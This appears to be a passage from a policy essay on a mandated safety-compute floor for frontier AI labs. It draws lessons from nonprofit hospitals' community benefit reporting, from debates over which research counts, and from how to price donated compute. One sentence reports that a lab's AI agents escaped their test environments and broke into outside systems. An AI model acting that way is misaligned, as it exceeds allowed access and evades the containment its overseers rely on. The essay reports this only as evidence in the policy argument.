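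These probabilities rest on assumed risks, as do those in Gan's model of racing labs. In this model, Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a test where the danger continues afterwards, a constant safety share chosen under the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The comparisons between schedules are more useful to a legislator than any single figure, because the advantage of starting early and the 63.5 percent threshold both remain when the starting probability is lowered from 75 to 25 percent.

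### Whether people and ideas are the real limit

A critic could accept this arithmetic and still say that chips are the wrong thing to require. On this view, safety research lacks good ideas and people who can test them, so a lab would have little useful to do with several billion dollars of extra compute. Bengio and colleagues give the objection some support, writing that safety problems, unlike capability problems, will not be solved simply by more computing power and bigger models, and that some may need breakthroughs.

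If the imaginary large lab had 200 safety researchers, a 25 percent floor would give each of them about $44 million of compute a year, up from about $6 million. Some could use it well, for example by training large models with deliberate flaws and testing ways to find them. Others work on theory or read small samples of model behaviour and would have little use for it. A lab under pressure to use up its quota would be tempted to relabel ordinary experiments as safety work.

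Experience at OpenAI points the other way. Its Superalignment team had skilled people and ideas, but a lack of chips held up its more ambitious projects. Compute can also substitute for people as AI takes over more of the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) lists additional AI researchers and more parallel experiments among the main things that compute gives a lab. If that is right for capability research, it should also hold for safety research that AI systems can do and people can check. Work that depends on human judgement would benefit less.

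In Gan's model, if the critic were right and, say, nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated compute, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent would speed up learning by only about 12 percent. The funding threshold would then rise to 116 percent, so any extra safety compute should come from capability research, because slowing that research leaves more time for the learning that needs no dedicated compute. A shortage of ideas therefore supports a cap on capability research, or a base that includes salaries, and weakens the case for a large compute floor. It also favours phasing a floor in over several years so that labs have time to hire and train people.

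### Whether a mandate would help foreign rivals

The other common objection is that a safety share would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". The Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Lobbyists used similar arguments to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The article's two writers reject the idea that America is in a race it must win whatever the consequences.

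Parrack accepts the concern about China but argues that the United States has room to slow down. By Parrack's estimate, the country has about nine times China's AI compute, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally good. The American lab could give up part of that speed to fund safety and still keep pace.

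The competition objection is weak against a safety floor alone but considerably stronger against a floor combined with a required share for customers. Parrack's two figures fit the square-root rule in Gan's model, since the square root of 3.5 is close to 1.9. Suppose the imaginary large lab had that advantage and its Chinese rival changed nothing. If the lab met a 25 percent safety floor entirely from capability research, its research would still run about 1.5 times as fast as the rival's. If it also had to give 70 percent to customers, its research would run at little more than half the rival's speed.

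Even so, the slowdown would affect both countries. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and could steal the models or the methods behind them. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Safety failures also cause delays. Parrack notes that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems.

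Parrack's case depends on the compute lead. A safety floor leaves that lead intact because the chips stay in American hands and a lab could move them back to capability research in an emergency. Astral Codex Ten's November 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the best strategy for the United States is to preserve its compute advantage and protect its technical secrets. Anthropic has also called for tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese firms from copying American models. If those controls failed, or if China pooled the chips of all its labs, the lead that makes room for the safety share would shrink. Legislators could allow for this by tying the size of the floor to regular estimates of the lead.

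An agreement with China would remove most of the objection, since both countries' labs would then carry the same burden. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. A safety share that American labs could sustain only because they were ahead would be hard to offer to China on equal terms.

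## Defining what counts

A 25 percent floor has little effect if a lab can count most of its ordinary work towards it, so the list of qualifying work matters as much as the percentage. American hospitals have reported their spending against such a list for more than fifteen years. Many of their poorest patients gained insurance during that time, so the filings show how reported spending changed when the need for charity fell.

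### What hospitals may count

Schedule H divides a hospital's spending into 17 categories, all listed in *Association of Nonprofit Hospitals' Charitable Activities With Unreimbursed Medicaid Care* (Stoecker, Demosthenidy and colleagues, 2020). Eight cover care for poor patients, training, research and health programmes. The other nine cover "community building", such as housing and workforce development, which the IRS may accept if the hospital can show a link to community health. The form also has lines for bad debt and the Medicare shortfall, which the IRS does not accept.

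| Category | What it covers | Does the IRS count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity care | Free or discounted treatment under the hospital's written policy | Yes |
| Medicaid shortfall | The cost of treating Medicaid patients, minus what Medicaid pays | Yes |
| Other means-tested programmes | The same gap for other public programmes for people on low incomes | Yes |
| Community health improvement | Health programmes outside ordinary treatment, and the cost of organising community benefit | Yes |
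| Health professions education | Training for doctors, nurses and other staff | Yes |
| Subsidised health services | Services that run at a loss, such as burn or neonatal units | Yes |
| Research | Medical and health research | Yes |
| Donations | Cash and goods for community health groups | Yes |
| Community building (nine categories) | Housing, economic development, environmental work and similar projects | Only with a link to health |
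| Bad debt | Unpaid bills of patients who did not receive charity care | No |
| Medicare shortfall | The cost of treating Medicare patients, minus what Medicare pays | No |

One argument for leaving out the Medicare shortfall is that Medicare patients are the core of a hospital's business. They accounted for 52 percent of discharges, against 18 percent for Medicaid patients, in the hospitals examined in *Association of State Medicaid Expansion With Hospital Community Benefit Spending* (Kanter, Nabet and colleagues, 2020). A hospital that loses money on half its patients has a problem with its costs or its prices, and the loss is hard to call a gift to the public. The argument also applies to Medicaid, though less strongly because its patients are poor.

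The Medicaid shortfall is also the largest item. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $94 billion for all community benefit at nonprofit hospitals in 2021. The shortfall made up $41 billion of that, or about 45 percent, though the agency's brief labels it unreimbursed "Medicare". Charity care came to $15.7 billion, or 17 percent, and other means-tested programmes made up 1 percent.

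That label is almost certainly a mistake for Medicaid. According to the same brief, the IRS does not count Medicare losses, and the brief's next item is "other" means-tested programmes, which makes sense only after a means-tested programme such as Medicaid. The proportions also fit Kanter and colleagues' sample, in which the Medicaid shortfall was 3.4 percent of operating expenses, about 42 percent of the total community benefit of 8.1 percent. If the label does mean Medicaid, losses on Medicaid patients were more than two and a half times charity care. The remaining $36 billion or so went to training, research, subsidised services, health programmes and donations.

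The industry's own total is much higher. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Statement of Record for House Ways and Means Oversight Hearing* (2025) puts the benefit that tax-exempt hospitals provided in 2022 at nearly $150 billion, or 15.1 percent of their expenses. That total includes Medicare shortfalls and bad debt, which the IRS excludes. At general medical hospitals, the association's figures show a total benefit of 14.9 percent of expenses, of which the Medicare shortfall makes up 3.9 points and bad debt 0.2, together more than a quarter.

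Another study that the Congressional Research Service cites found that community benefit averaged 3.84 percent of hospital budgets in 2021. Hospitals did not quadruple their spending in a year, so most of the gap between 3.84 and 15.1 percent probably comes from what each side chose to count, though differences between the samples may explain some of it.

Schedule H makes the disagreement visible by listing bad debt and the Medicare shortfall on separate lines, so a critic can exclude them and a hospital can argue for including them. A reporting form for labs could do the same by requiring them to list work that serves safety but earns no credit.

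### What happened when Medicaid expanded

From 2014, the Affordable Care Act allowed states to open Medicaid to adults earning up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level. Many states did so and others refused, so researchers could compare hospitals in the two groups. Hospitals in the expansion states would have fewer uninsured patients to treat for free. If they felt bound to provide a certain amount of community benefit, they would likely spend the savings on other benefits, such as clinics or health programmes.

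Stoecker and colleagues tested this with the tax filings of 2,253 hospitals from 2012 to 2016. For each category, they subtracted the change in states that had not expanded Medicaid from the change in states that had. Charity care, which averaged about $4.2 million per hospital across the sample, fell by $1.11 million, while the reported Medicaid shortfall rose by $1.63 million. No other category changed by more than half a million dollars, and none of those changes was statistically significant. The total rose by only an estimated $0.10 million.

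The dollar figures are better evidence than the 2 percent changes in the study's summary, because the margin of error for the 2 percent fall in charity care includes zero. The estimate for the total is also imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a fall of $2.49 million to a rise of $2.69 million, so the study detected no change but could have missed a sizeable one.

Moving patients from charity care to Medicaid cannot by itself explain a steady total of reported community benefit. Suppose a hospital spends $10,000 treating an uninsured patient who qualifies for charity care, and reports that amount as community benefit. If the patient then joins Medicaid, which pays $7,000 for the same care, the hospital reports only the $3,000 shortfall, so its total should fall by $7,000.

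Several things could have filled the gap. Stoecker and colleagues suggest that people who had avoided hospital while uninsured now came for treatment, and that some small employers stopped offering health insurance because their workers qualified for Medicaid. When a patient moves from private insurance to Medicaid, the hospital can have a shortfall where it used to break even or make a profit. Hospitals may also have changed how they assigned costs to Medicaid patients, a calculation they do not have to send to the IRS.

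A hospital's reported community benefit can also rise when Medicaid covers a patient whose bill would otherwise have become bad debt. If the patient in the example had never applied for charity care, the hospital would have written off the $10,000 as bad debt and earned no credit for it. Once Medicaid pays $7,000, the hospital is better off by that amount, and the remaining $3,000 counts as community benefit.

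Kanter and colleagues found signs of this in a second study, which measured spending as a share of operating expenses at 1,666 hospitals from 2011 to 2017. After expansion, charity and subsidised care fell by 0.68 percentage points and bad debt by 0.17, while the Medicaid shortfall rose by 0.85, offsetting both declines. Spending on health programmes, education, research and donations fell by 0.24 points, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

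On average, hospitals had no savings to redirect, but those with at least 100 beds did. They saved 0.41 points because their charity care and bad debt fell by more than their Medicaid shortfall rose, yet they did not increase their spending on community programmes. Smaller hospitals lost 0.35 points and kept that spending roughly steady.

The study offers two explanations. Hospitals with sophisticated administrations may have used the influx of Medicaid patients to make their totals look better, since changing entries on a form costs less than running a programme. Or their costs may have been rising fast enough to absorb the gain. The filings don't show which is right. Under either explanation, a hospital that would have met a legal minimum on total community benefit before expansion would generally have met it afterwards too, while providing much less free treatment.

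Legislators have tried to prevent this in two ways. Texas requires that 4 points of its 5 percent minimum go to charity care. H.R. 3019, the pending federal bill, would require hospitals to treat Medicaid patients without limiting their number, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the resulting shortfall would not count towards the minimum. Free and discounted care, training, research and better facilities would count. Spending on facilities would count only up to half the value of a hospital's tax benefits, and buying other hospitals would not count.

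### Drawing the line inside a lab

Work that serves both safety and the business is a lab's closest equivalent to the Medicaid shortfall. There is a lot of it, the safety portion is hard to separate, and much of it would happen without a mandate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for good performance on tasks after it has learned to predict text. In this stage the model learns to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. A regulator therefore can't separate safety work from capability work by training stage, and a lab that counted the whole stage as safety would be including some of its most valuable capability work.

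Gan's model of safety spending gives another reason to define qualifying research carefully. Among the constant safety shares Gan tests, committing to one before anyone knows how productive safety research will be does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capability. A legislator therefore has much more room for error in setting the percentage than in deciding which research qualifies.

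Two attempts to draw the line appeared on 17 November 2026. In the first, Dean and Larsen count compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even when the same work also improves safety. Their central examples are:

- experiments to improve algorithms and data;
- generating or filtering training data;
- training more capable models;
- using the lab's own models to support any of these.

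Under the proposal, customers' conversations also count as capability compute when the lab trains on them. Such conversations take up 2 percent of compute in the proposal's invented example. An AI classifier and human reviewers would sort computing jobs into capability and non-capability work, and every report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects.

Read literally, "any" would leave almost nothing on that side, because even a study of why models lie might teach a lab something about training them. Dean and Larsen's category for other research is looser and allows "minimal" spillover. They concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They mainly want to prevent a lab from making large capability gains with compute it has reported as something else.

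The second attempt, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), sets two tests for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that passes these tests would treat everything a lab does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that labs can use the remaining compute for safety, and so that outside customers keep their access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

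They would much rather classify harmless work as capability research than let capability research through as something else. Activities that use little compute hardly matter to them. They exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capability total, but they would drop either exclusion if reviewers found it too hard to apply.

A legislator can't simply copy either definition, because both come from proposals to cap capability research. To enforce a cap, a regulator has to recognise capability work, but to enforce a floor it has to recognise safety work, and much of what a lab does is neither. Westover and Sheffield sensibly leave narrow product development outside their cap, but it shouldn't count towards a safety floor either. If a law defined safety research as all research that isn't capability research, a lab could meet the floor by redesigning its app.

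Counting too much work as capability research also does harm, which differs between a cap and a floor. Under a cap, a lab that wants to run a mixed project has to give up other capability work to make room for it, and may drop the mixed project instead. Under a floor, the lab can run the project but gets no credit for it. Both rules push labs towards safety research that stays far from the training of frontier models. Some of that research is excellent, but the people trying to make the next model safe also need to experiment with how the lab trains it.

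The AI Futures Project tries to avoid classifying research by its purpose. In its proposal, compute counts toward the 25 percent safety minimum if the lab publishes all the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors only have to check whether the lab published the work. A lab would have little reason to put its best capability ideas into this part of its budget, because its competitors would get them too. And outsiders could easily spot a flagrant abuse.

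The rule removes the competitive reward for capability work without stopping the work. If a lab published a training method that saved a tenth of its compute, every rival could make the same saving. The lab would gain no lead, but the whole industry would move faster, including the Chinese companies the group hopes to slow down. A lab could also fill the quota with published work unrelated to AI's dangers. It is unclear whether "outputs" includes trained models. If it does, a lab might have to release a powerful model to get credit for making it safer. If it doesn't, the lab can keep its most valuable result private.

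### Six borderline projects

The table applies the three approaches to borderline projects. The entries follow from the general principles, but the people who proposed those principles might decide a particular case differently.

| Project | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield | Publication rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Capability | Probably capability | Counts if the lab publishes the code and results, which it has commercial reasons not to do |
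| Running misuse filters on customers' requests | Separate category | Probably not capability | Needs an exception, since attackers could study the code |
| Interpretability | Not capability if spillover is minimal | Not capability if narrow | Counts |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Not capability if they only serve safety | Not capability if narrow; often too small to matter | Counts, with exceptions for hazardous details |
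| Filtering weapons information out of training data | Capability on a literal reading | Doubtful, so probably capability | Code counts; the removed material must stay secret |
| Training an AI system to do safety research | Capability | Probably capability | Counts, but rivals get the system's code |

**Following instructions.** A model that does what its user asks is easier to control, but it is also easier to sell. Labs therefore have a strong commercial reason to train for this, and counting it as safety research would mostly reward spending they would do anyway. A regulator could make an exception for separate training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, if the lab can show which chips ran it. The rest should count as capability research, or at least as product work.

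**Misuse filters** are smaller models that check customers' requests for signs of misuse, such as help with a cyberattack. Dean and Larsen put them in a category of their own, and a floor should do the same. In their example of a lab that has slowed down, the filters take 11 percent of compute and non-capability research takes another 11 percent. Counting the filters would double the lab's apparent safety share, to 22 percent, without any new research. Designing a better filter is research and could qualify, but running one on millions of requests is an operating cost, like a hospital's security staff. Lawmakers who want more filtering should require it directly.

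**Interpretability.** Researchers in this field study the internal workings of models to find out why they behave as they do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific problems on the way to safe AI. A method that explains why a model gives deceptive answers might also help engineers find out why it fails at mathematics. Under a strict test, this practical work is therefore more likely to count as capability research than attempts at complete reverse-engineering are, although it may do more for safety. A better test is whether the lab uses the findings to choose how it trains its next model for general ability.

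**Dangerous-capability tests.** These measure whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. A hacking test also shows whether the latest round of training improved the model's programming, so both safety and capability teams can use the result. Dean and Larsen count all evaluations as part of the lab's internal use of its own models, then divide that compute by its effects. A regulator could credit these tests only if the lab neither trains on the test tasks nor uses the scores to choose between training methods. Many of the tests need few chips, so misclassifying those would barely change the compute total. It would matter more under a floor that included salaries, because the tests take a lot of expert time.

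**Filtering training data.** A lab can keep a model from learning how to make pathogens by removing the instructions from its training text. Dean and Larsen list data filtering as a capability activity, because labs usually filter data to make models better. Their general test, however, would count removing weapons information as safety work, since it adds no useful ability. The lab would have to show that it filtered only to remove dangerous material, and it would have an incentive to describe its ordinary quality filtering the same way.

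**Automated safety research.** OpenAI's Superalignment team was working towards an automated researcher. Training such a system is capability research under Dean and Larsen's test, and probably under Westover and Sheffield's, because an AI that can do safety experiments can do experiments on anything. That classification seems correct. But once the system exists, the compute it uses on narrow safety questions could count as safety research, provided the lab records what each copy was working on.

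These cases suggest combining the approaches. Narrow safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous skills, could count whether or not the lab publishes it, because some of the details are hazardous. Mixed work could count only if the lab publishes it, because this is where the AI Futures Project's rule does most to discourage disguised capability research. A law could also limit mixed work to half of the requirement, the way H.R. 3019 limits spending on hospital facilities. The imaginary large lab could then use mixed work to meet up to about $4.4 billion of its $8.75 billion floor. The fraction is arbitrary, but the limit would keep a lab from meeting the whole requirement by classifying mixed work generously.

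### The hospitals' argument for flexibility

Hospitals have long opposed narrow definitions, and some of their reasons are good. The American Hospital Association argues that a small rural town in Montana does not need the same services as Phoenix. A hospital might do more good with a mobile clinic or a mental health programme in schools than with another million dollars of charity care. Studies the association cites found that nonprofit hospitals were considerably more likely than others to offer unprofitable services such as psychiatric and hospice care. A minimum that counted only free treatment would give hospitals a reason to close those services.

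The association concludes that only the community that receives the benefit can judge it fairly, and that the IRS should not both define and evaluate it. But the hospital carries out the required assessment of local needs, and residents who disagree with its choices have no vote on them. The association also cites decisions from Kansas in 1925, Texas in 1940 and Virginia in 1965 in which state courts refused to tie nonprofit status to a fixed amount of free care. Texas legislators have since set percentages despite the court's refusal.

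Labs could make a stronger version of the same case, because nobody knows which kinds of safety research will work and the field changes direction quickly. DeepMind's interpretability team changed its approach within about a year, and a statute that credited only the older approach would have penalised the change. Legislators would be slow to update a list of qualifying research, and lab researchers usually know before anyone else which questions have become urgent.

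But the hospitals' main reason for flexibility is that each one serves a different place. Frontier labs train similar models by similar methods and expose the same public to the same dangers, so no lab has local circumstances that would justify its own definition of safety research. One list could apply to every company and still change over time. An agency could revise the qualifying categories each year after consulting outside researchers, while the statute itself fixed the exclusions, such as product development and running misuse filters. The agency could then add new kinds of research but could not remove the core of the duty by reinterpreting it, the way the IRS did for hospitals in 1969.

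## Putting a value on the contribution

Even when everyone agrees on which work qualifies, someone still has to estimate its dollar value. Using much the same hospital filings, one group of analysts concludes that nonprofit hospitals return 11 times what they receive in tax benefits, while another concludes that most return less than they receive.

The 11-to-1 figure comes from *Estimates of the value of federal tax exemptions and community benefits* (2025), which the accounting firm EY prepared for the American Hospital Association. It compares $148.9 billion of benefits in 2022 with $13.2 billion of federal tax that the hospitals did not pay. The Lown Institute, a health care think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares each hospital's community spending with the value of its tax benefits, and calls a shortfall in spending a "fair share deficit". Lown found 77 percent of hospitals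 in deficit on 2020 data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Nonprofit Hospitals Skimp on Care for Poor, Report Says* (2023), and 80 percent on 2021 data. Its latest report, *Hospital Fair Share Spending, 2026* (2026), puts the share at 52 percent for fiscal 2023.

### Which taxes an estimate covers

EY's federal total consists of $9.7 billion in income tax, $3.4 billion from tax-exempt bonds and $0.2 billion in unemployment tax. *Estimation of Tax Benefit of US Nonprofit Hospitals* (Plummer, Socal and Bai, JAMA, 2024) estimates a much higher benefit, $37.4 billion for 2021.

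The EY and JAMA estimates are close on the items they both cover. *State and local tax exemptions drive more than half of nonprofit hospitals’*, from The Journalist's Resource, puts the JAMA total for EY's three items at $13.8 billion. The rest of JAMA's $37.4 billion comes from sales tax ($9.1 billion), property tax ($7.8 billion), state income tax ($3.7 billion) and donations ($3.2 billion).

In its 2025 report, EY estimated state and local taxes for the first time, at $41.1 billion, about twice the JAMA figure. That raises its total to $54.4 billion, so the hospitals' own accountants now estimate a larger tax benefit than the academics do. The return is 11 to 1 on the federal exemption alone, but less than 3 to 1 on the total. The American Hospital Association's press release for the report, *Nonprofit Hospitals’ Value to Communities 11 Times Their Federal Tax Exemption* (2025), gives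 only the higher ratio.

Part of the gap probably comes from sales tax. EY estimated it on operating and capital expenses, while the JAMA study used only medical supplies, according to the Lown Institute's *Methodology details* (2025). EY describes its figures as an upper bound because hospitals that had to pay tax would take steps to reduce it.

The analysts also treat donations differently. Suppose a hospital receives $100 million in gifts. EY adds nothing to the value of the exemption, because it reasons that the tax deduction benefits the donors, many of whom would otherwise give to another charity. Lown adds $23 million, its estimate of the tax the donors save. The JAMA team assumes that a taxable hospital would receive no gifts, so it adds the full $100 million.

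Past losses matter because taxable companies can deduct them from later profits. If a hospital lost $30 million last year and earned $50 million this year, a 21 percent tax on this year's profit alone would be $10.5 million, but only $4.2 million after deducting the loss. The JAMA team does not allow for earlier losses, while EY allows for ten years of them. *The Estimated Value of Tax Exemption for Nonprofit Hospitals* (Godwin, Levinson and Hulver, 2023), a study for the health research organisation KFF, also allows for losses and estimates the exemption's value at $28.1 billion for 2020.

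None of these totals includes the profit a wealthy hospital can make by borrowing. A hospital with $500 million in savings could pay for a new building itself. If it instead borrows the $500 million through tax-exempt bonds at 3.5 percent and keeps its savings invested at 6 percent, it gains $12.5 million a year. Adding such profits raises the JAMA total to about $44 billion, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Large nonprofit hospitals taking full advantage of low-interest debt, untaxed investments*.

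H.R. 3019 would set each hospital's minimum at the value of its exemptions, so the choices made in valuing them would determine what it legally owes. The IRS would have to decide how to treat gifts, losses and borrowing before any hospital knew its minimum, which would rise and fall with the hospital's profits. *The Federal Tax Benefits for Nonprofit Hospitals*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, suggests that the IRS issue guidelines for valuing the exemption. A lab without an exemption would avoid this part of the dispute, over what the exemption is worth.

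### Which benefits and which hospitals

The result depends at least as much on which benefits are counted as on which taxes are. EY's $148.9 billion includes $40.4 billion for community building, Medicare shortfalls and bad debt, most of which the IRS does not count as community benefit. The table combines EY's figures for 2022 with the spending estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites and the JAMA team's tax total, both for 2021.

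| Benefits counted | Tax benefits counted | Return per dollar of tax benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything EY includes, 2022: $148.9 billion | Federal only: $13.2 billion | $11.28 |
| Everything EY includes, 2022: $148.9 billion | Federal, state and local: $54.4 billion | $2.74 |
| The same without community building, Medicare shortfalls and bad debt: $108.5 billion | Federal, state and local: $54.4 billion | $1.99 |
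| All community benefit, 2021: $94 billion | JAMA total: $37.4 billion | $2.51 |
| The same without the Medicaid shortfall: $53 billion | JAMA total: $37.4 billion | $1.42 |
| Charity care alone, 2021: $15.7 billion | JAMA total: $37.4 billion | $0.42 |

Lown's list is shorter than EY's. It includes charity care, subsidised services, health programmes, donations and community building, but leaves out the Medicaid shortfall, training and research. Lown excludes training because Medicare already pays hospitals for it and only about a quarter of resident doctors later report working in underserved areas. It excludes research because a hospital's studies are unlikely to improve health in its own neighbourhood. These exclusions most affect university hospitals, which are prominent among the hospitals with the largest deficits in Lown's analysis.

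The Congressional Research Service also cites a study in which 80 percent of hospitals spent less on "total community benefits" than their tax benefit in 2021. The study is almost certainly the Lown Institute's, because Lown's *More than 1,900 nonprofit hospitals receive more in tax breaks* reports the same 80 percent, the same range of spending (0.25 to 8.84 percent of hospitals' budgets) and nearly the same average. That makes the word "total" misleading, because Lown left out the Medicaid shortfall, the largest item that hospitals report.

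The fall from 80 percent in deficit to 52 percent does not show that hospitals became more generous. For the 80 percent figure, Lown applied a single threshold of 5.9 percent of spending to every hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *20 hospitals, systems where charity care lags behind tax breaks*. That was the average tax benefit, but in the JAMA study 7 percent of hospitals received half of the total. Nearly a third of hospitals were losing money, so they would have owed little or no income tax anyway. A hospital with a $100 million budget might spend $3 million on its community and avoid $2 million in taxes. Under the flat threshold it would have had a deficit of $2.9 million, although it gave $1 million more than it received.

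Starting in 2025, Lown estimated each hospital's taxes separately, and the share of hospitals in deficit fell to 54 percent. UPMC Presbyterian in Pittsburgh went from a $268 million deficit, the second largest in the country, to a $70 million surplus. The two reports cover different years, 2021 and the average of 2020 to 2022, but a change in spending is unlikely to explain a swing that large. The separate estimates also have weaknesses, especially in Michigan, which does not regularly assess tax-exempt property. In the 2025 report, Lown estimated every Michigan hospital's property tax from a national ratio.

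By Lown's 2026 figures, nonprofit hospitals together received $38.8 billion in tax benefits and gave back $37.1 billion, or about 96 cents on the dollar, even by Lown's narrow list of what counts as giving back. Lown's case is strongest on distribution. Hospitals in deficit received $27.5 billion and gave back $12 billion, while hospitals in surplus received $11.3 billion and gave back $25.1 billion. The Mayo Clinic alone had a deficit of $366 million, the largest of any nonprofit hospital, according to MPR News' *Mayo Clinic lags behind other nonprofit hospitals on charity care, community spending* (2026).

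That kind of gap is not visible in EY's national total. EY also based its tax and benefit estimates on different groups of hospitals, 2,415 for taxes and 2,813 for benefits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit hospitals delivered $149B total community benefit in 2022*. It then scaled both up to the whole field. There are only about five frontier labs, so one generous lab could raise the industry average well above a legal minimum while another did almost nothing. A regulator would therefore need a separate figure for each lab.

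### From list charges to cost

The amounts on Schedule H also depend on how a hospital prices free treatment. Hospitals have a list charge for every service, but insurers and public programmes usually pay much less. If hospitals could report free care at list charges, they could appear more generous by raising prices that few patients pay.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule H (Form 990)* therefore include one worksheet for calculating charity care at cost and another for calculating the ratio of a hospital's patient care costs to its charges. A hospital that spends $200 million on patient care and bills $800 million at list charges has a cost-to-charge ratio of 0.25. Suppose it gives away treatment with a list charge of $50 million, and a state fund grants it $3 million specifically to treat those patients.

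- Cost of the free care: $50 million × 0.25 = $12.5 million
- Net contribution after the grants: $12.5 million − $3 million = $9.5 million

The list charge is more than five times the net contribution. If the hospital's tax benefits were worth $12 million, it would appear to return about four times what it received if its free care were valued at list charges, but its net contribution would be $2.5 million less than it received. Raising prices would not increase the net contribution. If the hospital doubled every charge, the list charge for the free care would rise to $100 million, but the ratio of cost to charges would fall to 0.125 and the care would still cost $12.5 million.

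The ratio is an average for the whole hospital, but markups differ between departments. The net contribution would be $7 million if the free care were mostly scans and drugs that cost the hospital 20 percent of their list charge, and $12 million if it were mostly nursing that cost 30 percent. In its *2008 Schedule H (Form 990) Instructions* (2008), a draft from the form's first year, the IRS told hospitals to use their "most accurate costing methodology". That could be the standard ratio, a different ratio, a cost accounting system or a mixture. A hospital that can calculate its costs in two ways has an obvious incentive to choose the higher result.

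These differences make comparisons between hospitals less reliable. The Nebraska Hospital Association told members in its survey for fiscal 2023 that a uniform method was not yet possible because some used cost accounting and others used the ratio. Medicare and the IRS also define charity care slightly differently, so a hospital can report two amounts for the same year. Zare and Anderson found in *Beyond the Bottom Line* that these differences are usually minor, so the definition of charity care is a much smaller problem than the choice of categories.

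Deducting revenue is simple when a grant pays for a named service, but some states also direct extra Medicaid payments to hospitals, which can raise what they receive to the level private insurers pay. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget thinks these payments have probably eliminated the Medicaid shortfall in at least some states. A hospital that left them out would report a loss it did not have.

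Discounts cause a similar problem. The Catholic Health Association advised one hospital not to report a blanket discount for uninsured patients as charity care, because the IRS definition covers only patients who meet the hospital's criteria for financial help and cannot pay. By the same reasoning, a lab that offered every university 30 percent off its list price would be setting a price for a group of customers, and it would be contributing only if that price were below its cost.

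### Pricing a lab's compute

The list price of compute is a poor guide to a lab's contribution, just as list charges are a poor guide to a hospital's. Suppose a lab donates 10 million chip-hours to outside safety researchers. A cloud company lists the chips at $4 an hour, but each hour costs the lab $1.50, including electricity, the building, maintenance staff, and the chip's purchase price spread over its working life. The donation is worth $40 million at the list price and $15 million at cost.

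Valuing compute at the wrong price could greatly weaken a spending floor. The imaginary large lab, with its $35 billion compute bill, would have to spend $8.75 billion on safety under a 25 percent floor. If it could value its safety compute at $4 per chip-hour while paying $1.50, it could meet the requirement with about 2.2 billion chip-hours, which would cost it $3.3 billion, or 9.4 percent of its compute bill.

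Setting the minimum in chip-hours avoids the problem, provided the regulator converts different chips to a common unit. The regulator needs prices when the minimum is based on revenue or the research budget, or when the law lets a lab choose between giving chips, hiring staff and paying outside laboratories. In those cases the regulator should use the same cost per chip-hour for the safety work as for the lab's total bill.

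Cost may understate what the researchers receive. If they would otherwise have rented the same chips for $2 an hour, the donation saves them $20 million. But the duty concerns what the lab gives up, and rental prices can change sharply while the lab's cost stays the same. Cost is a less reliable measure when a lab rents chips from a cloud company that owns part of it, because the two can agree on a price that suits them both. An auditor could compare that price with what the cloud company charges unrelated customers.

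The calculation also assumes that the researchers could use all 10 million hours. Suppose the lab reserves 6 million chip-hours for them. The other 4 million are spare hours between the lab's own jobs, which it can take back at short notice. Many experiments need a large group of connected chips for days at a time, so the researchers use only 1.5 million of the spare hours. The lab had already paid for those chips, so the extra cost of using them is mainly electricity, at perhaps 20 cents an hour.

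| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| List price, all hours offered | 10 million × $4 | $40 million |
| Outside rental price, all hours offered | 10 million × $2 | $20 million |
| Full cost, all hours offered | 10 million × $1.50 | $15 million |
| Full cost, only hours used | 7.5 million × $1.50 | $11.25 million |
| Full cost for reserved hours, electricity for spare hours used | 6 million × $1.50 + 1.5 million × $0.20 | $9.3 million |

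The last method best matches what the lab gives up. It gives the lab a small credit for spare chips, and that credit is worth keeping because a student with no other access can do useful work on them. A lab that wanted more credit would have to reserve chips it could otherwise use.

Old chips need a similar correction. After a lab has written off the purchase price, an older chip might cost it only 40 cents an hour to run. If the lab donated mostly time on old chips and valued it at the fleet average of $1.50 an hour, it would report nearly four times its cost. The regulator could require labs to use a separate cost for each generation of chip.

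### Staff and overheads

Compute use can be metered, but staff costs depend on how people divide their time between safety and other work. A lab could ask its staff to record their hours, but they would know that the company preferred hours to be counted as safety work. Much of a researcher's pay may also come as shares. If the lab valued these at the current price, a rise in the share price could double its reported safety spending without any new hires. Valuing the shares at their price on the day the lab grants them would prevent that.

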